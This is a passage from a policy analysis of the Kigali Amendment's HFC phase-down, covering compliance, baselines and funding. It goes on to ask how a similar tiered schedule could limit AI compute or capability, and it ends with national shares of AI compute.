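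Fifteen of the other countries still outside the amendment belong to Group 1: Afghanistan, Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Jamaica, Libya, Myanmar, the State of Palestine, Sudan, Suriname, Timor-Leste and Yemen. The remaining four are non-Article 5 parties: Kazakhstan, Monaco, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are among the five non-Article 5 countries that won an easier schedule in Kigali. In all, five of the 15 countries with easier terms have not joined, compared with 17 of the other 183 parties, so an easier schedule was not enough for some governments. The concessions may still have helped. They went to countries that were already reluctant, and India and Saudi Arabia might have stayed out without them.

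At least one latecomer has shown interest in easier terms. In July 2026 Azerbaijan, which had recently ratified, asked the parties to discuss two paragraphs of the amendment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Those paragraphs let the parties give a non-Article 5 country the later schedule, so Azerbaijan presumably wanted to join the five countries already on it.

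### Falling use and the 2024 freeze

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the world produced and consumed more HFCs in 2023 than in any earlier year, and less in 2024. Article 5 parties reached their own peak a year sooner, in 2022, which was two years before Group 1's freeze and seven years before its first cut. In 2016, global use was still growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

The totals include only the parties that report, and the number of reporting parties changes from year to year. Most Group 2 countries joined too recently to have affected the trend much. The fall in Article 5 use therefore comes mainly from Group 1, and probably depends heavily on China, which accounted for about 60 per cent of developing countries' HFC consumption in 2016.

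Most countries have also kept within their limits. According to the Ozone Secretariat, all but one non-Article 5 party met their first targets, and almost all Group 1 parties met the 2024 freeze. A few Group 1 governments found mistakes in their baseline data as their records improved and asked the parties to approve corrections.

The Environmental Investigation Agency was more worried, reporting in December 2025 that 14 of the 122 countries with enough data had used more than their baseline in the latest year available. Eleven of them were at least 25 per cent over, and two had used more than double their baseline. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) traces this count to the Fund's secretariat and adds that 13 of the figures were for 2024 and one was for 2023, before the freeze. About 11 per cent of the countries counted were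 therefore over their baseline in the freeze's first year, so "almost all" seems slightly overstated.

Both accounts can still be roughly right. The count of 14 combines countries' official reports to the Protocol with data they sent to the Fund, and some countries may correct their figures. Each country also counts once, whether it is a small island or a large manufacturer, so the total does not show how much HFC use exceeded the limits.

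The pandemic explains at least part of the problem. If a country's imports collapsed in 2020 and 2021, its baseline is unusually low, and it can exceed its ceiling when imports return to normal. The parties took a decision in 2023 on countries whose baselines the pandemic had affected, and gave Saint Lucia, one of the 14, a compliance deferral until its 2026 data are available.

### Why most ceilings are loose

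By contrast, most Group 1 countries benefited from a baseline well above their recent HFC use, mainly because the baseline includes an HCFC component equal to 65 per cent of their old HCFC baseline. By 2020–2022, many had already replaced more of their HCFCs than that percentage implies.

The Environmental Investigation Agency calculated that Article 5 parties were still using 41 per cent of their HCFC baseline, on average, in those three years. That average is uncertain because its 2021 and 2022 figures cover countries with only about two-fifths of the total HCFC baseline. All 147 countries had reported for 2020, when the share was 49 per cent. Crediting 49 per cent of the HCFC baseline would have lowered the Group 1 baseline in the earlier example from 142.8 to 134.8 units.

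The HCFC component also weakens Group 1's first cut, which lowers the limit to 10 per cent below the baseline in 2029. If the component makes up more than 10 per cent of a country's baseline, the new limit is still higher than the country's average HFC use in the baseline years.

The table shows how this works in seven of the eleven Group 1 countries that submitted phase-down plans to the Fund in late 2025. The figures are in thousands of tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

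| Country | HCFC share of baseline | Average HFC use, 2020–2022 | Baseline | HFC use, 2024 | Planned limit, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 60% | 155 | 390 | 390 | 331 |
| Mongolia | 49% | 29 | 57 | 56 | 52 |
| South Africa | 37% | 8,678 | 13,843 | 10,049 | 11,822 |
| Ethiopia | 34% | 229 | 347 | 200 | 312 |
| Tanzania | 17% | 182 | 219 | 143 | 197 |
| Angola | 9% | 3,537 | 3,878 | 3,878 | 3,490 |
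| Serbia | 6% | 3,082 | 3,262 | 2,900 | 2,936 |

Of the 73 plans the Fund had approved, 61 would let a country's HFC use in 2029 exceed its average in the baseline years. Botswana's plan would allow more than twice that average, even though its limit is 15 per cent below its baseline. The Environmental Investigation Agency concluded that the Kigali schedule was unfit for cutting HFC use this decade.

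That judgement is fair if the aim is to use less HFC in 2029 than in 2021, but it is less fair as a measure of what the plans achieve, because many countries still have HCFCs to replace and growing demand for cooling. Most of the new plans forecast that HFC use would rise by 3 to 6 per cent a year without them. Yet five of the eleven countries used less HFC in 2024 than in the baseline years, so steady growth is a doubtful assumption for them.

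Some countries use almost all of the extra allowance. Botswana's HFC use in 2024 was 152 per cent above its baseline-year average and 0.04 per cent below its ceiling. Angola reported using 19 tonnes less than its ceiling of 3.9 million tonnes. Such close matches could mean that a government issued import quotas for its full allowance and importers used all of them, or that officials reported the quotas instead of actual imports. Ethiopia and Tanzania, however, left more than a third of their allowances unused.

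### Whether countries inflated their baselines

The HCFC component of a country's baseline was fixed in advance, but the country could raise the rest by using more HFCs in the baseline years. Each extra tonne of CO2-equivalent raises the three-year average by a third of a tonne, and every later limit rises in proportion. This adds about 5.9 tonnes to the total a Group 1 country may use from 2024 to 2050, and about 5.5 tonnes to the total a Group 2 country may use from 2028 to 2050.

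A tonne of gas that a country imports and leaves in a warehouse still counts as consumption. Companies may also stock up without encouragement from their government if they expect it to base future quotas on past imports. Group 1 countries knew their baseline years more than three years in advance, and Group 2 countries more than seven.

**China and the rest of Group 1.** HFC use in Article 5 (developing) countries peaked in 2022, the last of Group 1's baseline years, and then fell. This pattern would be expected if countries had inflated their baselines. TEAP also found that China's HFC production was already significantly below its 2029 limit.

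But there are other plausible explanations. Customers who put off buying air conditioners in 2020 and 2021 may have bought them in 2022. Manufacturers were also replacing R-410A with the less potent HFC-32, so total use in CO2-equivalent could fall even while factories made more air conditioners. And the HCFC component alone could leave China well under its limit, even if its companies did nothing to raise their figures.

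Figures for each gas would help distinguish these explanations. If the physical tonnage of HFCs dropped suddenly after 2022, stockpiling would be more likely. If the tonnage held steady while the mix of gases changed, substitution would explain the fall better.

Smaller countries' data are erratic as well. The Environmental Investigation Agency noted that several had reported "anomalously large increases" during the baseline years. Somalia asked to revise its 2022 figure, which would raise its baseline from 1.28 to 1.48 million tonnes. Because the baseline is a three-year average, the revision implies about 600,000 tonnes of additional use in 2022, compared with an original average of about 709,000. Somalia still agreed to keep its planned limit for 2029. Many governments had only recently begun to record HFC imports, so a sudden increase may simply mean that officials were counting more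 of them.

Group 2's baseline years run to the end of 2026, so TEAP had to estimate all ten baselines. It reported that India's HFC production was significantly below the expected limits for both the 2028 freeze and the 2032 cut.

The HCFC component could explain this too. TEAP gives India's HCFC-22 production baseline as about 2,400 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage. That equals roughly 43,600 tonnes of gas, or 79 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and 65 per cent of it adds about 51 million tonnes to India's HFC production ceiling. India's entire HFC consumption was 57 million tonnes in the latest annual figures TEAP had in 2024.

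India has so much spare allowance that it would gain little in the next few years from inflating its baseline, though a higher baseline would still help it after the steep cut in 2047. Its HFC consumption was already growing quickly before the baseline years began, so further growth in 2024–2026 would not be suspicious in itself.

Baseline inflation would be harder to detect in the Gulf because there is less earlier data to compare against. The IIR notes that Saudi Arabia has estimated its HFC consumption from its share of the total HCFC baseline, a method for countries that lack HFC data for their baseline years. All five Gulf states that have ratified did so after the baseline years began. If one of them reports a jump in 2025, the cause could be stockpiling, rising demand or the first complete count.

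Atmospheric measurements offer an independent check, but they detect gas only after it escapes. Refrigerant that someone has bought may sit in a warehouse or a new air conditioner for years before it leaks. The monitoring network also has gaps, especially in developing regions. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties could not agree on arrangements for new stations.

The by-product HFC-23 shows why an independent check is useful. Emissions calculated from atmospheric measurements do not match what governments report. Argentina, India and Mexico reported generating the gas in 2024 but emitting none. The Environmental Investigation Agency found this surprising, because recent studies had shown that even plants with the best controls release some.

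This evidence is consistent with inflated baselines but does not prove that any country inflated its own. Group 2 is still untested, because the parties will not know its baselines until 2027 and its limits have not yet restricted anyone's HFC use.

### Projected climate benefits

The Ozone Secretariat projects that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It says the Kigali schedule will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, which would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. It cites a 2022 study by Guus Velders and colleagues, who based their projections on existing policies and recent trends in atmospheric concentrations.

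These figures are hard to reconcile. If annual emissions rose steadily from 1.45 to 4.26 billion tonnes, they would total about 86 billion over the 30 years. Preventing more than 80 billion would leave less than 6 billion, about four years of emissions at the 2020 rate. The schedules allow far more HFC use than that. The 80 billion figure may come from an older, higher projection, or be based on gas sold instead of gas emitted. TEAP's 2016 estimate for the North American proposal was based on gas sold and was similar, at 86.5 billion.

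The projected benefit also depends on countries keeping to the schedule. The projection presumably includes reductions by Iran, Iraq and Qatar, which have not agreed to them.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much HFC use Group 2's delay adds. In that example, a country that used 100 units in 2020, with growth of 10 per cent a year, was allowed about 1,387 more units by 2050 under the Group 2 rules. India, Pakistan and Oman together used about 69 million tonnes in their latest years of data, so 100 million tonnes is a reasonable guess for all ten Group 2 countries in 2020. On that assumption, the delay allows about 1.4 billion tonnes of additional use.

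Growth of 15 per cent would raise this to about 1.9 billion tonnes over the period 2028 to 2050. The Centre for Science and Environment's 2016 calculation suggests an upper bound of about 5 billion, because it put every developing country except China in the later group. The delay would therefore reduce the projected benefit of 80 billion tonnes by roughly 2 to 6 per cent. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it compares permitted use with projected benefits and assumes that the ten countries would have met the earlier dates.

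### The 2027–2029 funding round

In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for the next three years. Of this, $360 million is new money and $335 million is unspent money from earlier rounds. TEAP had estimated that the Fund would need much more:

| Purpose | TEAP's estimate in May 2026, $ million |
|---|---|
| Phasing out HCFCs | 451–573 |
| Phasing down HFCs | 702–1,053 |
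| National ozone offices and standing costs | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,755 |

allAfrica reported that by November TEAP had lowered its estimate of the funding needed to $1.230–1.692 billion. The agreed budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of that. New contributions are also lower than in any of the eleven previous three-year rounds since 1994, even before adjusting for inflation. In those rounds they were never below $400 million, and in the last one they reached about $526 million.

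Donors had objected to TEAP's method in July. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted TEAP to use countries' actual consumption instead of the maximum they were allowed. Australia and the United States also said the last funding round had provided far more than developing countries needed. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the Fund to receive the amount TEAP said was necessary.

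The donors' first objection results from the loose baselines. TEAP replied that its instructions required it to calculate cuts from the baseline. TEAP also treated the whole HCFC component as HFC use in repair and maintenance that the Fund would pay to reduce. If a country has never used that allowance, the estimate includes the cost of eliminating HFC use that does not exist.

Some of TEAP's other assumptions raise its estimate and others lower it. TEAP assumed that all the developing countries still outside the amendment would join by 2029, which it admitted was optimistic. But it left out the cost of project management units and deducted 15 per cent of manufacturing costs to account for foreign-owned companies, which the Fund does not support. Reversing those two choices could raise the total by about 15 per cent.

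Spending has also been slow. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, worth only $174.5 million in total. A smaller budget may therefore be enough for now, especially since TEAP expects HFC producers in China and India to need no money before 2030 to convert their plants. But TEAP estimates that another $1.1–1.3 billion will be needed for 2030–2032, and Group 2's first cut is due in 2032.

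## What an AI schedule would count, and what a delay would cost

A Kigali schedule limits a country's yearly HFC consumption, which governments can count. A similar schedule for AI would also need a quantity that governments can count. Most candidates involve compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining) and then refine it (post-training). Running the finished model is called inference.

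### Baseline, freeze and step in AI terms

Kigali averages three years of a country's own use, which works when use grows slowly. AI computing grows much faster. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Suppose a state's chip purchases grow at that rate, from 100 units to 250 and then 625 over three baseline years. The baseline is the average, 325 units, about half of the last year's purchases. If the freeze came two years after the last baseline year, as it does for Group 2, purchases would have grown to about 3,900 units, and the freeze would require a 92 per cent cut from that level. The same timetable required a 9 per cent cut in the earlier HFC example, or 25 per cent without the HCFC component. The freeze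 is the easiest stage under Kigali, but here it would be a severe shock, and every government would have a strong reason to ask for later baseline years.

The later steps are percentages of the baseline, which makes sense for purchases but less for chips that a state already owns. The state could meet a lower limit on those only by selling, destroying or switching off some of them. The Montreal Protocol never required owners to take gas out of working machines.

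### Four things to count

| Quantity | What it captures | How to check it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips acquired per year | Growth in computing power | Sales and customs records | Chips already owned, computing rented abroad |
| Total compute held | Capacity to train and run AI | Ownership records, inspections of data centres | Better software, small or hidden collections of chips |
| Compute per training run | Scale of the largest models | Monitoring of what chips are doing | Better algorithms and data, any number of smaller runs |
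| Measured capability | What a model can do | Tests by outside auditors | Abilities that the test misses or that developers add later |

The closest AI equivalent to HFC consumption is the number of chips a country acquires each year. A government could calculate this by adding production to imports and subtracting exports. Epoch AI already uses customs records to estimate national shares of AI chips. But the parties would have to drop the Protocol's exception for finished products, or chips could enter a country uncounted inside servers.

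The larger difficulty is that chips keep working for years without new supply. Machines that leak refrigerant need refills, so a limit on each year's supply eventually limits use. If a state's purchases of compute have long grown 2.5-fold a year, and it now holds 100 units, it bought 60 of them in the past year. A freeze at 60 units a year would let it reach 340 after four years, ignoring chips that wear out. An 80 per cent cut, to 12 units a year, would still let it reach 148. A complete ban on purchases would leave it with the original 100.

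This also makes inflating a baseline more tempting. A country that imports extra HFCs to raise its baseline must store or sell the gas, whereas a state that buys extra chips gets a higher ceiling and can also use the chips.

A limit on total compute held would cover the chips already in place. Emberson used chip sales to calculate that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same data, gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The stock has grown faster than yearly purchases partly because it includes the surge of 2023, when new capacity grew roughly sixfold. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

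Ownership is concentrated enough to make inspection practical. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But the existing totals would be weak evidence against a government. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how they are estimated from earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press.

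Counting operations per second also misses improvements in how well chips run models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A state could stay under a ceiling on raw compute and still run far more AI.

The third candidate, compute per training run, limits the size of individual models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The limit applies to each run, so a country's average past use is no guide to where to set it. The parties would need to agree on one limit for everyone or one for each tier. Checking compliance is also more intrusive than reading customs forms, because inspectors must know whether chips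 are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access.

A training limit also misses gains from other sources. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws assuming that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering. A limit can also miss gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If inspectors count only the small model's training, they miss the compute used to train the larger one.

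### Limits on measured capability

Governments could avoid some of these problems by limiting what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring this with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Lower perplexity is better, and researchers often report its logarithm, called pretraining loss.

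Perplexity tracks pretraining well but captures little of what later training adds. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards successful answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have stopped very little of OpenAI's progress before 2026.

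Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this gap in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. If the result holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might do less because developers would put more effort into post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also objects in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

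Developers could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble deciding whether an unusual training method was an attempt to cheat. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as part of a broader set of measures.

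Broader capability scores would include the effects of post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into a single scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. But such a scale has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares it to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. A Kigali-style step of "10 per cent below baseline" would therefore have no clear meaning. The scores also cannot be added across models as tonnes of CO2-equivalent can, so a country would have no total to limit. Governments could still use a score as a threshold above which a model needs approval.

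### Three designs

Under a declining cap, the parties set a ceiling and lower it on fixed dates. Of the three designs, only this one is a phase-down. A later tier would keep a higher ceiling for longer, as Group 2 does.

A cap on AI training compute might have to decline just to hold capability steady. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap must fall by two-thirds each year to keep effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) constant. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, close to the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. Lowering the cap would not remove the effects of earlier training, since models trained before a reduction would still work afterwards.

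Every state would eventually have to report large training runs and admit auditors, but some states could start later. Staggering these duties would not limit AI. The parties could agree on it without a baseline, and no state's allowance would grow during the delay. But other governments would know less about the late starters in the meantime, and the parties would lack the data to set a cap if they later wanted one.

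The third design is a cap that starts low and rises when states meet safety conditions. Under Pachocki's proposal, which is of this type, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A later date would not help a state under such a cap, because it would prolong the restriction. A concession equivalent to Group 2's would be a higher starting cap or an easier condition.

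Writing the condition is the hard part, and the Kigali parties never defined even their growth threshold. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the condition should reflect the real level of risk and be easy to verify, but that these aims usually conflict. A date is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. A council of experts could judge safety, but governments might not accept its verdict. Companies with money at stake would also work towards whatever the text required, whether or not that made AI safer.

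Raising a cap could also lead to a sudden jump. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers held back by a perplexity limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could catch up quickly once the limit rose. Under a cap on training compute, developers would use the better algorithms immediately, but unused chips could pile up. The parties could reduce the jump by raising the cap in small steps. Larsen and colleagues add that even a temporary delay can be worthwhile if the time gained matters more than the faster progress afterwards.

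### What four years of delay would be worth

At 10 per cent annual growth, average HFC use rises by 46 per cent over the four years between the two groups' baselines. If use doubled every year, it would be 16 times as high after four years. The table applies the same calculation to published growth rates for AI, and its last column gives the delay that would produce a 46 per cent increase.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Factor after four years | Delay equal to four years of HFC growth |
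|---|---|---|---|
| HFC use in the example | 1.1× | 1.46 | 48 months |
| Yearly doubling | 2× | 16 | 6.6 months |
| Chips acquired per year | 2.5× | 39 | 5.0 months |
| Total compute held | 3.3× (2.7–4.1×) | 119 (53–283) | 3.8 months |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× | 625 | 2.8 months |

The last growth rate comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These trends may not last four years. Epoch AI sees some signs, though not statistically significant ones, that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024. Spending by the leading developers shows no such slowdown. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

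Even so, a concession comparable to Group 2's later baseline would last only three to five months in AI. A tier that short would be of little use, since a treaty takes longer than that to enter into force. Negotiators could avoid this problem by giving each tier a fixed limit instead of a percentage of its own past use. Kigali's HCFC component partly does this, and in the earlier example it reduced the advantage of the later baseline from 1.46 to 1.36.

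A fixed number would still be worth more each year as algorithms improved. For a training cap, the calculation is:

**effective compute after t years = cap × aᵗ**

Here *a* is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If *a* is 3, algorithms improve by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, over four years. A developer at the cap could then train a model that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start.

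The threefold rate is close to the result in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Newer estimates vary enormously:

| Estimate | Improvement per year (*a*) | Factor after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on model designs, projected to 10²³ operations | 2.2× | 25 |
| 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 52 (10–1,600) |
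| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | 10,000 (16–6.25 million) |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60× | 13 million |

The first row uses a yearly rate that Epoch AI worked out from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The second uses the halving time of 8.4 months, and its 95 per cent interval, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Epoch AI's range is an 80 per cent interval, and its author said the guess might change from day to day. The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and it depends on weights that the author chose subjectively.

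A fixed cap might slow algorithmic progress, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that ten years of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, but a gain of thousands-fold at much larger scales. Estimates of progress from a period of growing compute may therefore be too high once compute stops growing. But the paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, far below any proposed cap.

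Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small when companies measure progress every few months. In his invented example, holding compute constant reduces a year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, but compounded over four years, that difference would reduce the total gain from about 123-fold to 39-fold.

Other evidence suggests the older estimates are too low. Most leave out much of the progress in post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this does not mean algorithms are improving seven times faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in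 three of four capability measures, which it attributed to reasoning models.

Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so an 81-fold increase in effective compute does not make a model 81 times as capable. When the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, their compute increases 81-fold in 2.7 years. Four years under a fixed cap would therefore allow about as much progress as larger training runs alone used to bring in 2.7 years. If algorithmic progress were tenfold a year, the cap would allow 5.7 years' worth.

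A state without any cap would gain from both trends, and its effective compute would rise about 50,000-fold in four years if training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year. If capped states got the same algorithms, its advantage over them would come only from larger training runs, a factor of 625. A country that cuts HFCs late adds some warming to a global total, but a single model trained in the uncapped state could matter far more than that state's share of the world's compute would suggest.

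### What could replace restricted AI

HFC limits were tolerable because households could keep their cooling while manufacturers changed the gas. The closest equivalent in AI is a model trained with less compute than the limit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current systems, and newer models trained under the limit would improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's runs of 10²⁶ after about four years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take two years.

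Permitted models would also get cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance keeps falling, with better algorithms alone cutting it about threefold a year. This progress weakens a fixed cap, but it also reduces the cap's burden on the states that accept it.

Specialised tools could replace some uses of general-purpose AI. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot plan a cyberattack. But biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialised tools, largely for reading literature, writing and coding (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A laboratory that gave up its general-purpose model would still need something for that work, and could rent access to a model in another country if its government was willing to depend on a foreign supplier.

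The safety of these substitutes is less certain than a refrigerant's. A tonne of HFC-32 has the same warming effect whichever machine it leaks from, but the same AI model can be used to check software for flaws or to exploit them. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An agreement that kept such models available as substitutes would also leave that risk in place.

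Some governments also want AI that is better than their rivals'. An air conditioner cools a room just as well if the neighbours own a better one, but a cyber defence system may fail against a more capable attacker. For such uses, a weaker model cannot replace a stronger one unless rivals are also limited.

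## How states differ in compute, and the country tiers tried for AI chips

AI compute is far more concentrated than HFC use was in 2016. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips it makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

Epoch AI published this estimate in October 2026. Its customs-based method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross a border before anyone uses them. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models, partly because of US export controls.

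Epoch AI also keeps a list of large AI computing clusters. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* finds that, among the 482 existing clusters with a known location and performance, 77.6 per cent of the combined performance is in the United States and 10.8 per cent is in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the list, estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as minimums, because they include only systems that Epoch AI could verify.

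Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu used a different method in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They counted the "cloud regions", or groups of large, connected data centres, of nine companies that rent computing to the public. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that the 132 were in 33 countries. In nine of those countries, the chips were suitable only for running models, not training them.

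| What the estimate counts | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Peak performance of 482 known clusters | 77.6% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips | 26 (20%) | 22 (17%) | 84 (64%) |

China is almost equal to the United States in the cloud count, but the chip data show the United States with about seven times as much compute. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses the Oxford method, explains that the method records which types of chip each region offers but not how many. The count is therefore useful for identifying which countries have any AI compute for rent, but it is a poor measure of how much they have.

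### Compute in a country and compute its companies own

Hawkins and colleagues separate three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The answers can differ greatly. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and 72 per cent is located in the United States. These figures are close only by coincidence, because the five companies keep some of their chips abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

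*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. A host government can inspect such a data centre, tax it or cut off its electricity, but the operator is also subject to American law. Both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. If compute sovereignty requires data centres on a country's own territory run by its own companies, only the United States, China and a few European countries have it in the Oxford data. That may slightly understate the number of countries, since the nine companies counted do not include small local providers.

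The same mismatch appears elsewhere in the industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. They link Swiss companies to nine, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, and its companies account for one. They caution that neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location proves that a government controls the activity.

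A third party may be using the compute. Chinese companies rent AI chips in other countries, and Epoch AI excludes this rented compute from its estimate of chips smuggled into China. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

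A data centre in Malaysia that an American company runs for a Chinese customer could therefore count towards the total for Malaysia, the United States or China. The Montreal Protocol never had this problem on such a scale, because refrigerant has to be in or near the building it cools.

### What governments want from AI

A state's current stock of AI chips is a poor guide to its ambitions, and states' plans are harder to compare than their stocks. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they knew too little about its projects. Liu and Turobov found that government strategies tend to name visible goals, such as language models and investment, but omit the materials, packaging and networking equipment needed to reach them.

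**The United States** wants to keep its lead and sell its technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes the country as the global leader in advanced computing and says it is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial uses (BIS, 2026). Some American analysts want US allies to build computing capacity too. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

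**China** wants to replace American chips with its own but is far from doing so. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei plans much better chips by 2030, but without foreign memory chips its output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. China is also trying to spread AI through its economy. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, a goal that depends less on having the largest training clusters.

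**The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia** want to host some of the world's largest data centres. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. Humain, a Saudi state company founded the same month, plans to build about 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2034.

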